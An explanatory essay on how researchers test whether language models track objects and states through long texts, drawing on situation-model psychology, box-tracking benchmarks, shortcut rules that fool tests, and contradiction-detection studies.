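# Testing whether AI systems keep a coherent situation model over long contexts

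## What it would mean for a model to keep a situation model

A situation model is a reader's mental representation of what a text describes, including who is involved, where and when things happen, and why. It differs from a memory of the text itself. Someone who has finished a detective novel can usually say who was in the library at midnight but can almost never recite the sentence that put him there. The idea entered psychology in 1983 with two books, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and the other by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) says that before then, many and perhaps most cognitive psychologists had seen comprehension as storing a representation of the text itself and later retrieving it. Researchers have since applied the concept well beyond reading, and *From Words to Worlds*, a review of twenty-five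 years of this work, covers films, comics and everyday events.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce text by predicting what comes next, one fragment at a time. Developers now give them inputs as long as several novels and let them act on computers for hours. Both uses seem to require something like a situation model, since a fact on page 3 may no longer be true on page 300. But a right answer is weak evidence that a language model keeps a situation model. It could have followed the situation or found a sentence that happened to contain the answer, and on an easy question nobody could tell which it did.

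### How readers represent a text

Psychologists distinguish three levels at which a reader represents a text. The first is its exact words and grammar. The second, the textbase, contains the statements the text makes and the few inferences needed to connect them. The third, the situation model, represents what the text is about, and Graesser and Zwaan place most of the inferences people make while reading at this level.

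The sentence "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them" has a textbase of two statements, one about the turtles and the log and one about the fish and the turtles. The situation model is a scene with the turtles on top, the log in the middle and the fish below. A reader who has the scene also knows that the fish was under the log, which is in neither statement.

A situation model also differs from a schema, which represents a kind of situation. The standard example of a schema is the restaurant script that Schank and Abelson described in 1977, with its usual cast, props and order of events. A situation model of a restaurant visit represents one particular visit, and if the owner refused payment, the model has to include that. Readers use schemas to build situation models, which makes the two hard to tell apart from the outside. Since most customers pay, a correct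 answer to "Did he pay?" about a customer who paid could come from following the story or from knowing how such stories usually go. This is a greater worry with language models, because their training text contains more restaurant scenes than anyone could read in a lifetime.

The most influential proposal about what a situation model contains is the event-indexing model, which Zwaan, Langston and Graesser proposed in *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* (1995). Its basic unit is the event, and readers connect events in memory along five dimensions: time, space, protagonist, causality and intentionality (the goals behind what people do). The more of these a new event shares with earlier events, the more easily the reader fits it in. Zwaan and his colleagues tested the model with a verb-clustering task, which measures which of a story's events people group together,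 and reported strong support for it.

Each dimension of a situation model has its own rule about what the reader keeps active. Zwaan and Radvansky use the example of a student, Peter, who takes the elevator up to see his professor about a draft. Suppose he runs into a friend on the way and they chat. On the time dimension, the chat is now the latest event, and whatever happens next attaches to it. But Peter's errand is unfinished, so the reader also keeps that goal active and understands why he knocks on a door a few sentences later. On this account, the reader builds a small model of each clause and merges it into an integrated model of everything so far, before anyone asks a question about the text. Zwaan and Radvansky call this merging "updating".

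They also complain that experimenters had nearly always studied one dimension at a time. The same complaint applies to most current tests of language models, which are largely about where things are.

### The turtles and the sweatshirt

The turtle sentence comes from an experiment in *Sentence memory* (Bransford, Barclay and Franks, 1972), in which people listened to sentences and later took a recognition test. People who had heard the sentence above were tested on a version in which the fish swam "beneath it" instead of "beneath them", and they often believed they had heard that version before. Other people had heard that the turtles rested *beside* the log, with the fish again swimming beneath them. When "them" was changed to "it" in their test sentence, they rarely made this mistake.

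In both pairs, the two sentences differ by a single pronoun, so a reader who remembered only the wording should make the same number of mistakes on each pair. The textbase also changes in the same way, because the fish is beneath the turtles in one sentence and beneath the log in the other. The situation changes in only one pair. When the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, so both sentences describe the same layout. When the turtles are beside the log, the sentences describe different layouts, and people notice the switch.

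This well-known result has not replicated reliably. Jahn (2004) reproduced it only after signalling to participants that the spatial relation mattered causally. A Bulgarian replication by Rachev (2025) found no significant effect, although the public replication atlas that lists it records the outcome as uninformative. Jahn's interpretation, which seems sensible, is that people reliably represent a layout when it is relevant but may not otherwise.

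The second classic experiment concerns an object that a character keeps or leaves behind. Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem (1987), in *Mental models contribute to foregrounding during text comprehension*, wrote stories in two versions. In one story, John either puts on his sweatshirt or takes it off before going jogging. The story then follows John, using pronouns to keep him in focus, and never mentions the sweatshirt again. Two sentences after the sweatshirt is mentioned, readers see the word "sweatshirt" and have to say whether it occurred in the story. They took longer to respond when John had left it behind. A further experiment found the same pattern in how long people took to read a later sentence that referred back to the object.

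Here too, the two versions of the text match in every way that could matter to a reader who remembers only the text. They make equivalent statements, mention the sweatshirt equally often, and place the mention equally far from the test. They differ in where the sweatshirt is while John runs. Response times are indirect evidence, because they measure how easily a thing comes to mind and are a poor guide to how detailed the reader's picture is. Still, it is hard to see how a memory of the text alone could produce the gap in response times.

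Zwaan and Radvansky reviewed the literature and found no strong evidence that readers track spatial information spontaneously, although readers can do it when asked.

### How good people are at this

People can process a text without building a situation model. Zwaan and Radvansky give proofreading as an example, citing an experiment by Singer and Halldorson. Participants read that Terry was unhappy with either his dental health or his dental bill and phoned the dentist. When they read normally, the health version made them quicker to answer whether dentists require appointments, presumably because they had worked out why Terry was calling. When the experimenters told participants to proofread, the advantage disappeared.

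Ordinary reading can also go wrong without the reader noticing. Christianson and colleagues (2001) used sentences such as "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed." Grammatically, Anna is dressing herself, but readers can come away confident that she dressed the baby, without ever fully replacing their first guess. Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002), in *Good enough representations in language comprehension*, argue from such results that people sometimes process language only partially and often end up with an incomplete meaning.

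Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested this sort of tracking in people. They asked 48 participants to read short stories in which characters carried objects from place to place, and then to say where one object had ended up. Participants had 40 seconds for the story and 15 for the question. They were right 75.3% of the time when they had to produce the answer and 79.3% when they chose between options. When they had to produce the answer, accuracy fell from 87.2% for one object in one place to 65.0% for three objects moving among three places. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. These figures probably overstate human accuracy a little, because the analysis of each task excluded participants who scored below 50% on it.

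People do not track objects perfectly as they read, so a language model that occasionally loses one is making a mistake that people also make. A model with a perfect score may have achieved it by a method that has little to do with how people read.

### State tracking and the box task

Testing a machine calls for something more exact than "the situation". Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, a benchmark for long inputs, define state tracking in a way that covers most of the existing tests. There is a set of possible states and a set of changes, each of which turns one state into another. The text gives an initial state, q0, and then a sequence of changes, m1 to mT. To track the state is to compute qT, the state that results when the changes apply one after another:

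qT = mT( … m2( m1( q0 ) ) … )

The order of events affects the final state. If someone puts a coat in a box and then empties the box, the coat is no longer in it, but it would be if they had emptied the box first. Each step is simple, but chaining them is difficult because one missed change can cause errors in everything that depends on it. The state need not grow with the text. A person could track the current position of every object in pencil on one sheet of paper, however long the story, and could solve every task of this kind given enough time.

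Yen and colleagues contrast state tracking with recall, where the model has to find a fact stated somewhere in the text. In state tracking, the text need not state the answer anywhere. Programs are like stories in this respect. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) includes, as one of its basic cases, a variable that starts at 4 and is later set to 2.

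The example researchers use most is the box task, which Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023. A story lists what is in each of seven boxes, numbered 0 to 6, then describes a series of operations. *Put* adds a new object to a box, *remove* takes an object out, and *move* transfers an object from one box to another. The language model then has to complete a statement such as "Box 1 contains the". *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) uses stories with up to twelve operations, and its prompt includes a worked example with six. The table shows that example, with the operations numbered in order.

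| Box | At the start (q0) | Operations that touch it | At the end (q6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | car | 1: remove car; 3: put in plane | plane |
| 1 | cross | none | cross |
| 2 | bag, machine | 4: move map in from Box 6 | bag, machine, map |
| 3 | paper, string | 2: remove both; 6: put in coat | coat |
| 4 | bill | 5: remove bill | nothing |
| 5 | apple, cash, glass | none | apple, cash, glass |
| 6 | bottle, map | 4: move map out to Box 2 | bottle |

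No operation affects boxes 1 and 5, so a model can answer correctly about them by copying from the opening sentence, and a scorer could mistake this for tracking. For this reason, Kim and colleagues report accuracy separately by the number of operations that affected the box in question. Box 4 is empty, but this is never stated in the story, and a model can work it out only by applying the removal.

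### Three ways to a right answer

Pattern retrieval is answering from matching or recent text, or from a familiar regularity, without applying the changes. One such shortcut is a rule that finds the last phrase to mention a box and names whatever objects are in that phrase. In the story above, it correctly gives the plane for Box 0, the cross for Box 1, the coat for Box 3, and the apple, cash and glass for Box 5, but it fails on Boxes 2, 4 and 6. The rule scores four out of seven even though it ignores the difference between putting and removing. A test that asked mostly about the boxes it gets right would make it look like competent tracking.

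In on-demand reconstruction, a system applies the changes only after it receives a question. If the question is about Box 2, the system takes the bag and the machine from the opening sentence, adds the map from operation 4, and ignores the rest.

In incremental tracking, by contrast, the system updates a stored state as it processes each change. In the table's example, it rewrites the last column six times, so the answer is already stored when the question comes. Zwaan and Radvansky's account of human reading is incremental in this sense.

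Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, put the last two to language models as rival hypotheses. If tracking is incremental, there should be some representation at the end of the story from which one can read off the contents of every box, whichever box the question names. If it is on-demand, only the contents of the queried box should be there. (Their evidence favours on-demand reconstruction in the models they examined.)

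Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model tracks a situation incrementally or reconstructs it, because flawless versions of both give the same answers. A system that reconstructs goes back over the text for every new question and keeps no state that a new sentence could contradict. If a later sentence described someone taking the bill out of Box 4 a second time, an incremental tracker could detect the contradiction at once, while a system that waits for questions might never detect it.

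A situation model is coherent only if the answers to all the questions one could ask about a single moment fit together. A good score doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a language model answers that Box 2 contains the bag, the machine and the map, and also that Box 6 contains the bottle and the map. The first answer is right, so the model would get full marks on a test about Box 2 alone, even though its answers put one map in two boxes. Even a model that gets each of seven boxes right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all seven right only about 70% of the time.

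Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, illustrates how facts depend on one another with a story in which Mary picks up a football and walks into the kitchen. The football is now in the kitchen, though the sentence about walking does not mention it. If she puts it down and leaves, her location changes but the football's does not. Liu points out that one question at the end of a story tests only the state at one moment. Recovering the state after every sentence is more demanding, because the facts have to change at the right events, stay the same in between, and agree wherever one depends on another.

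A situation model can be coherent but false. A language model that missed operation 4, for example, would still place the map only in Box 6, which is consistent but wrong. Testers therefore need to measure coherence and accuracy separately, but most measure accuracy on one question at a time.

### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Attention lets the hidden state of one token draw on those of others. In a language model, each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. Yen and colleagues ran their tests on inputs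 of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

Under the one-way rule, the hidden states over the story cannot depend on a question that comes after it. A transformer that tracked the contents of Box 2 incrementally would therefore have to track every other box too, since the question might be about any of them. A transformer that instead reconstructed the contents on demand would have to do so at the question's tokens, where the number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take.

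Written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, loosens that limit. The model generates intermediate steps before it answers, and later tokens can draw on the text of those steps. Tang and colleagues describe this as offloading computation to the context. Written reasoning also makes it harder to say what counts as keeping a situation model. If a language model writes out the contents of all seven boxes after every operation, it is tracking them incrementally in its text, whatever its hidden states contain.

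Researchers mostly use probes to find out what the hidden states contain. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from hidden states, such as whether the map is in Box 2, and then tested on new stories. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain the information, but the language model may not use it. To test whether it does, *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) also uses activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on two stories that differ in one operation. For example, the map moves to Box 2 in the first story and to Box 3 in the second. The experimenter then reruns the second story, overwriting some of its hidden states with those from the first. If the model's answer about the map shifts from Box 3 towards Box 2, the replaced hidden states helped cause that answer.

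## Testing whether models follow objects through a story

The first claims that language models follow objects were based on probes and did not hold up under closer examination. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) gave two models descriptions of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour one beaker into another or drain one. Their probe correctly identified the contents of about 75% of the beakers from the models' hidden states.

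In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) sorted those beakers by what had happened to them. Each instruction changes at most two of the seven, so 62.7% of the beakers in the data still held their starting contents, and always repeating those contents would score 62.7%. Another 24.9% had started with liquid and ended up empty, and for these a single instruction to drain the beaker is enough to determine the answer. Only the remaining 12.4% require a system to combine the starting contents with a later change. The probe got 3.1% of these cases right and 86.8% of the rest.

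### Boxes, and the effect of code

Kim and Schuster designed the box task, with its seven boxes and its put, remove and move operations, to avoid such giveaways. They left out any operation that empties a box, since it would let a system ignore everything that came before. For the objects, they chose 100 ordinary nouns such as "book", "rock" and "brain". A model trained on thousands of recipes can guess that the eggs are in the bowl, but it can't guess from its training which numbered box a rock is in. A program then generated 2,200 stories of twelve operations each. Each story has a question about every box at the start and after every operation, for a total of 91 questions.

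For comparison, Kim and Schuster scored a guesser that randomly chooses up to three objects from those named in the same clause as the box. This guesser is much harder to beat than one that chooses from all the objects in the story.

Among the models they prompted with worked examples, only GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, consistently beat the guesser. After seven changes to a box, it still listed the contents exactly in more than a quarter of cases. Its predecessor GPT-3 and Google's smaller Flan-T5 mostly repeated the starting contents. GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3 in several ways, including training on human feedback, but a version trained on code without human feedback also did better than the GPT-3 models. Kim and Schuster therefore suspected that training on code explained the improvement. Writing a correct program requires knowing the current values of its variables, so code may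 reward tracking more strongly than ordinary prose does.

Kim and colleagues tested this suspicion by comparing open models with versions of the same models trained further on code. Code Llama, for example, is Meta's Llama 2 trained on about 500 billion more tokens of code. On boxes that at least one operation had changed, Code Llama clearly beat Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), and the DeepSeek model with extra code training also beat its parent. At 7 billion parameters, Code Llama gained little over Llama 2, and neither did better than the guesser on changed boxes. Further training on mathematics helped little or not at all, though some of the mathematics data sets were far smaller than the code ones. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also trained to follow instructions, got 64.9% of the changed boxes right.

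One result from this work is a good reason to distrust any single score on such a test. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama correctly answered 97.93% of the questions about untouched boxes and 4.34% of the questions about changed ones. Its overall score was 28.67%, so about a quarter of the questions must have been about untouched boxes. If untouched boxes had made up 62.7% of the test, as unchanged beakers did in the older data, the same model would have scored about 63% without being any better at tracking.

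ChatGPT had similar trouble in a 2023 experiment that Yang (2026) recounts in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. It had to report the state of a simple game world of boxes and keys as that world changed. Although the whole dialogue was in its context window, it lost track of earlier states and made up changes. Invented changes sometimes led to right answers by accident.

### The same stories for people and models

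Box stories resemble programs, so training on code may have helped mainly with the format. They are also a poor test of people, since, as Kim and Schuster conceded, most readers could not remember the contents of seven boxes. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote stories that people can follow without taking notes, in which a woman tidies her room and moves small things between a bag, a box, a basket and a drawer. In one story, Mia puts a pen in a small box, notices a coin in a drawer, moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts the wallet in the box with the pen.

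The stories have five levels of complexity. The first has one object in one container, and the second has one object that moves between two containers. The third has two objects and three containers. The fourth, which includes Mia's story, has three objects whose moves interleave. The fifth has four objects and four containers, and only models were given it because people in a pilot study already struggled with the fourth.

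Some questions were explicit and required the reader or model to name the place. For the implicit questions, people chose between options, while Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities the models gave to two continuations of the story. In one, Mia later takes the coin out of the basket, and in the other she takes it out of a different container. The implicit version is fairer to small models, which may have the information but fail to give a one-word answer on request.

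The 48 readers' accuracy on explicit questions fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the hardest they saw. On implicit questions, it fell from 89.0% to 76.0%. Each extra level of complexity cut the odds of a right answer by about a third. More complex stories are also longer, so Drożdż and Heilbron varied which object they asked about, and the drop remained after they accounted for how recently the story had mentioned that object. They also mixed in ten filler stories with questions about other details, to stop participants from reading only for containers.

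The models' accuracy on implicit questions rose steadily with size. In the Pythia family of open models, it rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters, barely above chance for a choice between two continuations, to 89.6% at 12 billion. According to Drożdż and Heilbron, Pythia already matched the human readers at 410 million parameters, far below the sizes at which the box studies had found any tracking. Like people, the Pythia models did worse on more complex stories. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, stayed near 100% at every level of complexity.

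Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to respond to requests, raised the scores of OLMo 2, another open model family, on explicit questions by as much as 52.4 percentage points. It did not improve scores on implicit questions, where the 1-billion-parameter version fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Explicit questions therefore partly measure whether a model can answer questions at all, so a low score on them is weak evidence that the model lost track of the object.

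A model might also guess from what usually goes where, since keys are often in drawers. To test this, Drożdż and Heilbron ran the same stories with the objects replaced by invented words, such as "pothlard" and "gallel", or by things that could not be there, such as a volcano or justice. Accuracy stayed within 3 points of the ordinary stories, even though the models assigned the stories with invented words probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower. This is good evidence that the models weren't guessing from familiar pairings.

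The comparison with people is uneven because readers had to answer from memory, whereas a transformer can draw on every token of the story when the question arrives. Kim and Schuster had argued that a proper comparison would let people reread the text after hearing the question, which would surely raise their score above 65%. These results also do not settle whether training on code matters, since the training data of both Pythia and OLMo 2 included code.

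A bigger problem is that the stories may not require a system to follow the objects. Drożdż and Heilbron print a sample explicit story for each of their eleven combinations of complexity level and queried object, and in all eleven the right answer is the last container named along with the object. The stories name whatever moves, so a system could find the last mention of the coin, report the container next to it and ignore the rest. The easiest implicit items are easier still, at least in the printed sample, where the wrong continuation involves a container that the story has not mentioned.

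### Two items worked by hand

Items small enough to check by hand make it easiest to see how much a shortcut can achieve. Item A reads: "The key is in Box 1. The cup is in Box 2. Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2. Remove the cup from Box 2. Put the cup into Box 1." Item B has the same first two sentences, followed by only one change: "Move everything in Box 1 to Box 2."

Here are five shortcuts that a system might use to say what is in each box:

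- First mention: leave every object where the story first put it.
- Every object ever named with the box: list all the objects that share a sentence with the box.
- Last sentence naming the box: list whatever objects appear in the last sentence that mentions the box.
- Last box named with the object: put each object in the last box that shares a sentence with it.
- Removed means gone everywhere: apply all the changes correctly, except that an object, once removed, never appears in any box again.

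| Method | A: Box 1 | A: Box 2 | B: Box 1 | B: Box 2 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True tracking | cup | key | nothing | cup, key | both |
| First mention | key | cup | key | cup | neither |
| Every object ever named with the box | key, cup | cup, key | key | cup | neither |
| Last sentence naming the box | cup | cup | nothing | nothing | neither |
| Last box named with the object | cup | key | key | cup | A only |
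| Removed means gone everywhere | nothing | key | nothing | cup, key | B only |

The rule "last box named with the object" gets Item A completely right but fails Item B, although Item A looks harder. Item A has three changes, including a removal and a return, and by the end the key and the cup have traded places. The rule still works because the key last appears in the sentence that moves it to Box 2, and the cup in the sentence that puts it into Box 1. Item B has only one change, but the sentence describing it does not mention the key. The last box named with the key is still Box 1, which is now empty.

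Conversely, the rule "removed means gone everywhere" passes Item B, where nobody removes anything, and fails Item A, where it leaves the cup out of Box 1. It also gets three of the four boxes right on Item A, so scoring box by box would give it 75% on that item.

The "last sentence naming the box" rule is right about Box 1 in both items, but its answers across boxes can't all be true. In Item A it puts one cup in two boxes, and in Item B it puts neither object in any box.

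### What models do when the shortcuts fail

Kim and Schuster had already tried changes like the one in Item B. In one set of stories, they added an operation that moves the contents of one box to another without listing them. In another, they included pairs such as a big brain and a small brain and left out the adjective wherever the box's current state made it unnecessary, so a reader had to know that state to tell which brain was meant. GPT-3.5 did better than the guesser on both kinds of story, but its lead shrank quickly as the number of changes grew. Google's T5, after further training on thousands of box stories, was almost perfect on the ordinary ones. It did slightly worse when Kim and Schuster trained and tested it on the new kinds, and almost all its mistakes came on the items that required knowing the current state.

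Models also have trouble with removed objects. Tang and colleagues suspected from their study of hidden states that models mark a removed object as gone from the whole story, not just from the box it left. The original box task could not reveal this, because it has only one of each object and a removed object never returns. So they wrote 300 items of each of three new kinds and counted how often a model wrongly omitted the object from the contents of the box in question.

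| Item | Box in question | Code Llama 13B leaves it out | Llama 3.1 70B leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0, when the hat is in Box 3 | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Remove the pill from Box 0, when there is also a pill in Box 3 | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put the peach in Box 0 | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The hat item is a bit unfair. A reader told to remove a hat from a box that does not contain it may well conclude that the writer got the number wrong and take out the hat that exists. The pill instruction, by contrast, is clear, and the model still loses track of a second pill that nobody touched. Item A above is the same kind of item as the peach one, and the larger model almost always gets these right.

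The rule "last box named with the object" also fails when a story mentions actions that do not happen. If Emma picks up a book and later does not place it on the shelf, the shelf is the last place named with the book, but the book is still in her hand. *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation* (Sar, Puri and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 100,847 questions built around such cases, set in 12 everyday settings, including offices, hospitals and restaurants. Its five difficulty levels range from short stories with no negation to stories with up to 25 actions, about 40% of them negated, in which characters also move around a grid.

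People averaged 94.3% on this test. GPT-4o, the best of the fourteen models, reached 59.3%, and its accuracy fell from 78.4% at the easiest level to 34.7% at the hardest. To measure the effect of negation, Sar and colleagues tested five models on matched pairs of scenarios with and without negated actions. Each model scored 23 to 24 percentage points lower on the scenarios with negation, and GPT-4o dropped from 72.4% to 49.3%. When they examined 500 errors by hand, the most common kind, at 47%, was treating a negated action as if it had happened. This mistake made up only 11% of people's errors, which were mostly miscounts and arithmetic mistakes.

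Telling the models to leave the state unchanged after any action containing "does not" helped only a little. With this instruction and a reminder to track the state, they scored roughly one to two points higher than when asked to reason step by step. All fourteen models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. This type of item is still useful, because a negated sentence looks like it describes a change but leaves the state as it was.

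### Who moved the wine, and who knows

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tests whether models track who moved an object and who knows about it, as well as where it is. Its stories come from the false belief task, which psychologists use to study how people reason about other minds. In one story, David leaves some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge while he is away. When David comes back for the wine, he should look in the garage. In a matching version, he sees Marta move it and should look in the fridge.

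There are 192 such passages. Each of the two places appears twice in every passage, and the researchers balanced which came first and which came last, so a rule like "pick the last place mentioned" doesn't help. They gave the passages to OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved at many points during training, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two places as the next word.

They also asked where the object was at the start and end of the same scenes, who put it in its first location, and who moved it to the second. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 generally learned to answer these simpler questions before it learned to predict where a mistaken character would look, and it answered them more accurately. That order makes sense, because working out what David believes requires knowing what happened to the wine.

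The model's answers did not fit a single sequence of events, though. It correctly reported where the object started and ended and who had moved it, but when asked who had put it in its starting place, it kept naming the character who moved it later. A system that names whoever handled the object most recently would make the same mistake.

The results for beliefs were even less stable. Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows where it is. But when the final sentence began "Marta thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model gave a higher probability to the garage. It was also more likely to favour the garage in stories where David had the false belief. In English, "thinks" often implies that someone is wrong, and the model seems to have followed this association even when the story contradicted it. The word also lowered the model's accuracy on stories in which David saw everything.

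*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports a related pattern in OLMo 2 at 50 points in its initial training. Accuracy on true-belief and false-belief stories diverged as training went on. Small models scored lower on the false-belief stories, while larger ones scored lower on the true-belief stories. A model that was only getting better at tracking who saw what should improve on both, so a growing tendency to predict that characters are mistaken seems at least as likely an explanation.

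These results come from OLMo 2 and Pythia, open models whose developers publish snapshots from the middle of training. Rivière and colleagues tested no models above 13 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

### Building items that catch the shortcuts

Some changes should leave the affected object unnamed, as Item B does. Without such changes, a system can locate each object from its last mention, however many moves the story has. Some objects should leave the story and come back, as the cup does in Item A, and some stories should have two objects with the same name. Otherwise a system can treat removal as permanent and still answer correctly.

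A story also needs boxes that nobody touches and sentences that change nothing, such as "Emma did not put the book on the shelf." Questions about an untouched box cannot show whether a system applies changes, but they can show whether it reports changes that didn't happen. GPT-3 became less accurate about boxes that ended up with their original contents as the number of operations in the story increased, even though it could have answered correctly by repeating the opening description.

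A longer item can combine these features: "The key is in Box 1. The cup is in Box 2. The coin is in Box 3. Remove the cup from Box 2. Put the cup into Box 1. Move everything in Box 1 to Box 2." Now Box 1 is empty, Box 2 holds the key and the cup, and Box 3 still holds the coin. All five shortcuts get Box 2 wrong and Box 3 right. Two of them, "last sentence naming the box" and "removed means gone everywhere", also correctly give Box 1 as empty, so a tester who asked about one box at random would fail to catch them two times out of three.

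It is safest to ask about every box and to count a story as correct only if all the answers are. Testers can also run the shortcuts on the finished test and publish the scores next to the models'. This takes almost no effort, and it would have shown immediately that a container-finding rule does very well on stories like those about tidying a room. No set of items can rule out every shortcut, but a test that defeats the obvious ones is much more useful than one that doesn't.

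Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, comes close to this standard. Each document puts five people in five rooms and then lists swaps, one per line, in the form "X and Y swapped rooms". No line after the opening names a room, so a system that picks the last room named with each person will always give that person's starting room. Lee found that on the five documents with 1,000 swaps, this method placed an average of 1.4 of the five people correctly. It got one document completely right, because everyone in it happened to finish where they started.

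A model got credit for a document only if it placed all five people correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five of the 1,000-swap documents when they could reason in writing first. Four other models, including the open Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, solved none, and Qwen just gave each person's starting room. These results show that the best current models can follow a thousand changes that a rule based on last mentions could not track, but five documents are too few to rank a model that scored five above one that scored four.

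Much of this ability depends on the written reasoning. In a separate test, Lee gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 sequences of changes to the order of five items. When it had to answer immediately, it got 3 of 100 right after only two changes. It typically copied the latest change and presented it as the new order. When it could write out intermediate steps, it got 96 of 100.

A model's accuracy depends on what it writes in its reasoning as well as how much. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) compares several ways of training models to reason about short stories with people, beliefs and objects. Models that restated each step and then wrote out the full current state reached 86.6% accuracy. Models that restated each step and described only what it had changed wrote about three-quarters as much and reached 43.8%. Accuracy fell as models wrote out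 the full state less often, until they did no better than a model that wrote no reasoning.

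## Testing whether models notice contradictions

The tests described so far all end with a question that indicates what a language model should look for. A contradiction comes without such a cue, so it is a good test of whether a reader is updating a situation model along the way.

### The vegetarian and the cheeseburger

Psychologists have used contradictions this way for more than thirty years, and their favourite story comes from Albrecht and O'Brien (1993). Mary arrives early at a restaurant where she is meeting her friend Joan. The story then continues in one of three ways, all of which appear in *Individual differences in updating information during reading* (Steiner, 2011), a master's thesis that O'Brien supervised. In one, Mary loves junk food and eats at McDonald's at least three times a week. In another, she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years and refuses to eat anything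 fried. The third describes only the restaurant's quiet atmosphere and country-style tablecloths.

All three then continue with the same filler, in which Joan arrives, the two friends chat for over half an hour, and they signal the waiter. The target sentence is "Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries." People took longer to read it when the text had described Mary as a vegetarian.

This design is the contradiction paradigm, in which paired stories differ only in whether an earlier passage conflicts with a later target sentence. The target and the filler before it are identical in every version. In the neighbouring sentences, two friends call the waiter over and one of them orders, which gives readers no reason to slow down. Psychologists would call the contradictory story locally coherent but globally incoherent. A reader who checked each sentence only against the last few would read the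 target equally fast in both versions, so the delay shows that the earlier passage still affects how people take in the new sentence.

Another possible explanation is that a passage about McDonald's makes "cheeseburger" easier to read by simple association. In that case, the junk-food version would be read unusually fast and the vegetarian version at normal speed. An experimenter can check for this by comparing both with the version about tablecloths.

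*Discourse updating*, a review by Richter and Singer, describes the same delay when a contradiction concerns place or time rather than a person's diet. Readers slow down at "The instructor came in" if they last read that Jane was waiting outside the door of her health club. They also slow down when they read that Claudia is waiting for Markus on a railway platform, although her train was due after his.

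But a reader can slow down without realising that anything is wrong. *Validation of illustrated texts* describes an experiment by Singer and colleagues in which people who were asked to judge the consistency of every sentence in a short story still missed nearly half of the inconsistent ones.

### Facts that are no longer true

The slowdown shows that readers consult earlier information, but not whether they consult a model of the current situation or only remembered facts. One way to find out is to correct a fact and then check whether the original version still slows readers down.

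On the "here and now" account, a reader's model represents the current state of affairs, so an outdated fact should stop mattering once it is corrected. On the memory-based account, words automatically call up anything in memory that resembles them, whether or not it is still true or relevant, a process the account's proponents call "dumb". Steiner illustrates this with an experiment about a driver who smells a terrible odour and sees a small black animal with a white stripe. Afterwards, people were quickest to name "skunk", but they also named "cat" faster than an unrelated word, even though a cat would not fit the story.

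O'Brien, Rizzella, Albrecht and Halleran (1998) tested the two accounts with a new version of Mary's story. In it, Mary remembers that Joan, as a joke, told everyone at a party that Mary was a strict vegetarian, so her ordering a cheeseburger is no longer a contradiction. If readers keep track of only the current situation, they should read about the order as quickly as when Mary loves junk food. They read it more slowly than that, but faster than when she really was a vegetarian.

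Zwaan and Madden (2004) attributed the earlier results to problems with the stories. When they used materials without what they saw as flaws, their results fitted the here-and-now account. O'Brien, Cook and Peracchi (2004) replied the same year in *Updating situation models*. O'Brien, Cook and Guéraud (2010) continued the argument in *Accessibility of outdated information*, objecting that some of Zwaan and Madden's critical words came at the end of a sentence. Readers pause there anyway to make sense of the whole sentence, and the pause could hide a small difference.

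In their new experiments, O'Brien and colleagues made some of the changes irreversible. In one story, Susan talks her husband out of cutting down the old oak outside her study, but then lightning strikes the tree and it has to be removed. After some filler, readers reach the sentence "All that remained of the tree was a stump." Although the change can't be undone, people still read this sentence more slowly than when Susan had agreed to remove the oak from the start. According to *Knowledge revision processes during reading* (Frick, Kendeou and Schüler, 2024), people usually read the consistent story fastest, the corrected one more slowly and the contradictory one slowest, and the differences carry over into the next sentence.

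Not all later experiments found this. Two that tried to fix the weaknesses in each side's stories gave results consistent with the here-and-now account, but they did not rule out the other account.

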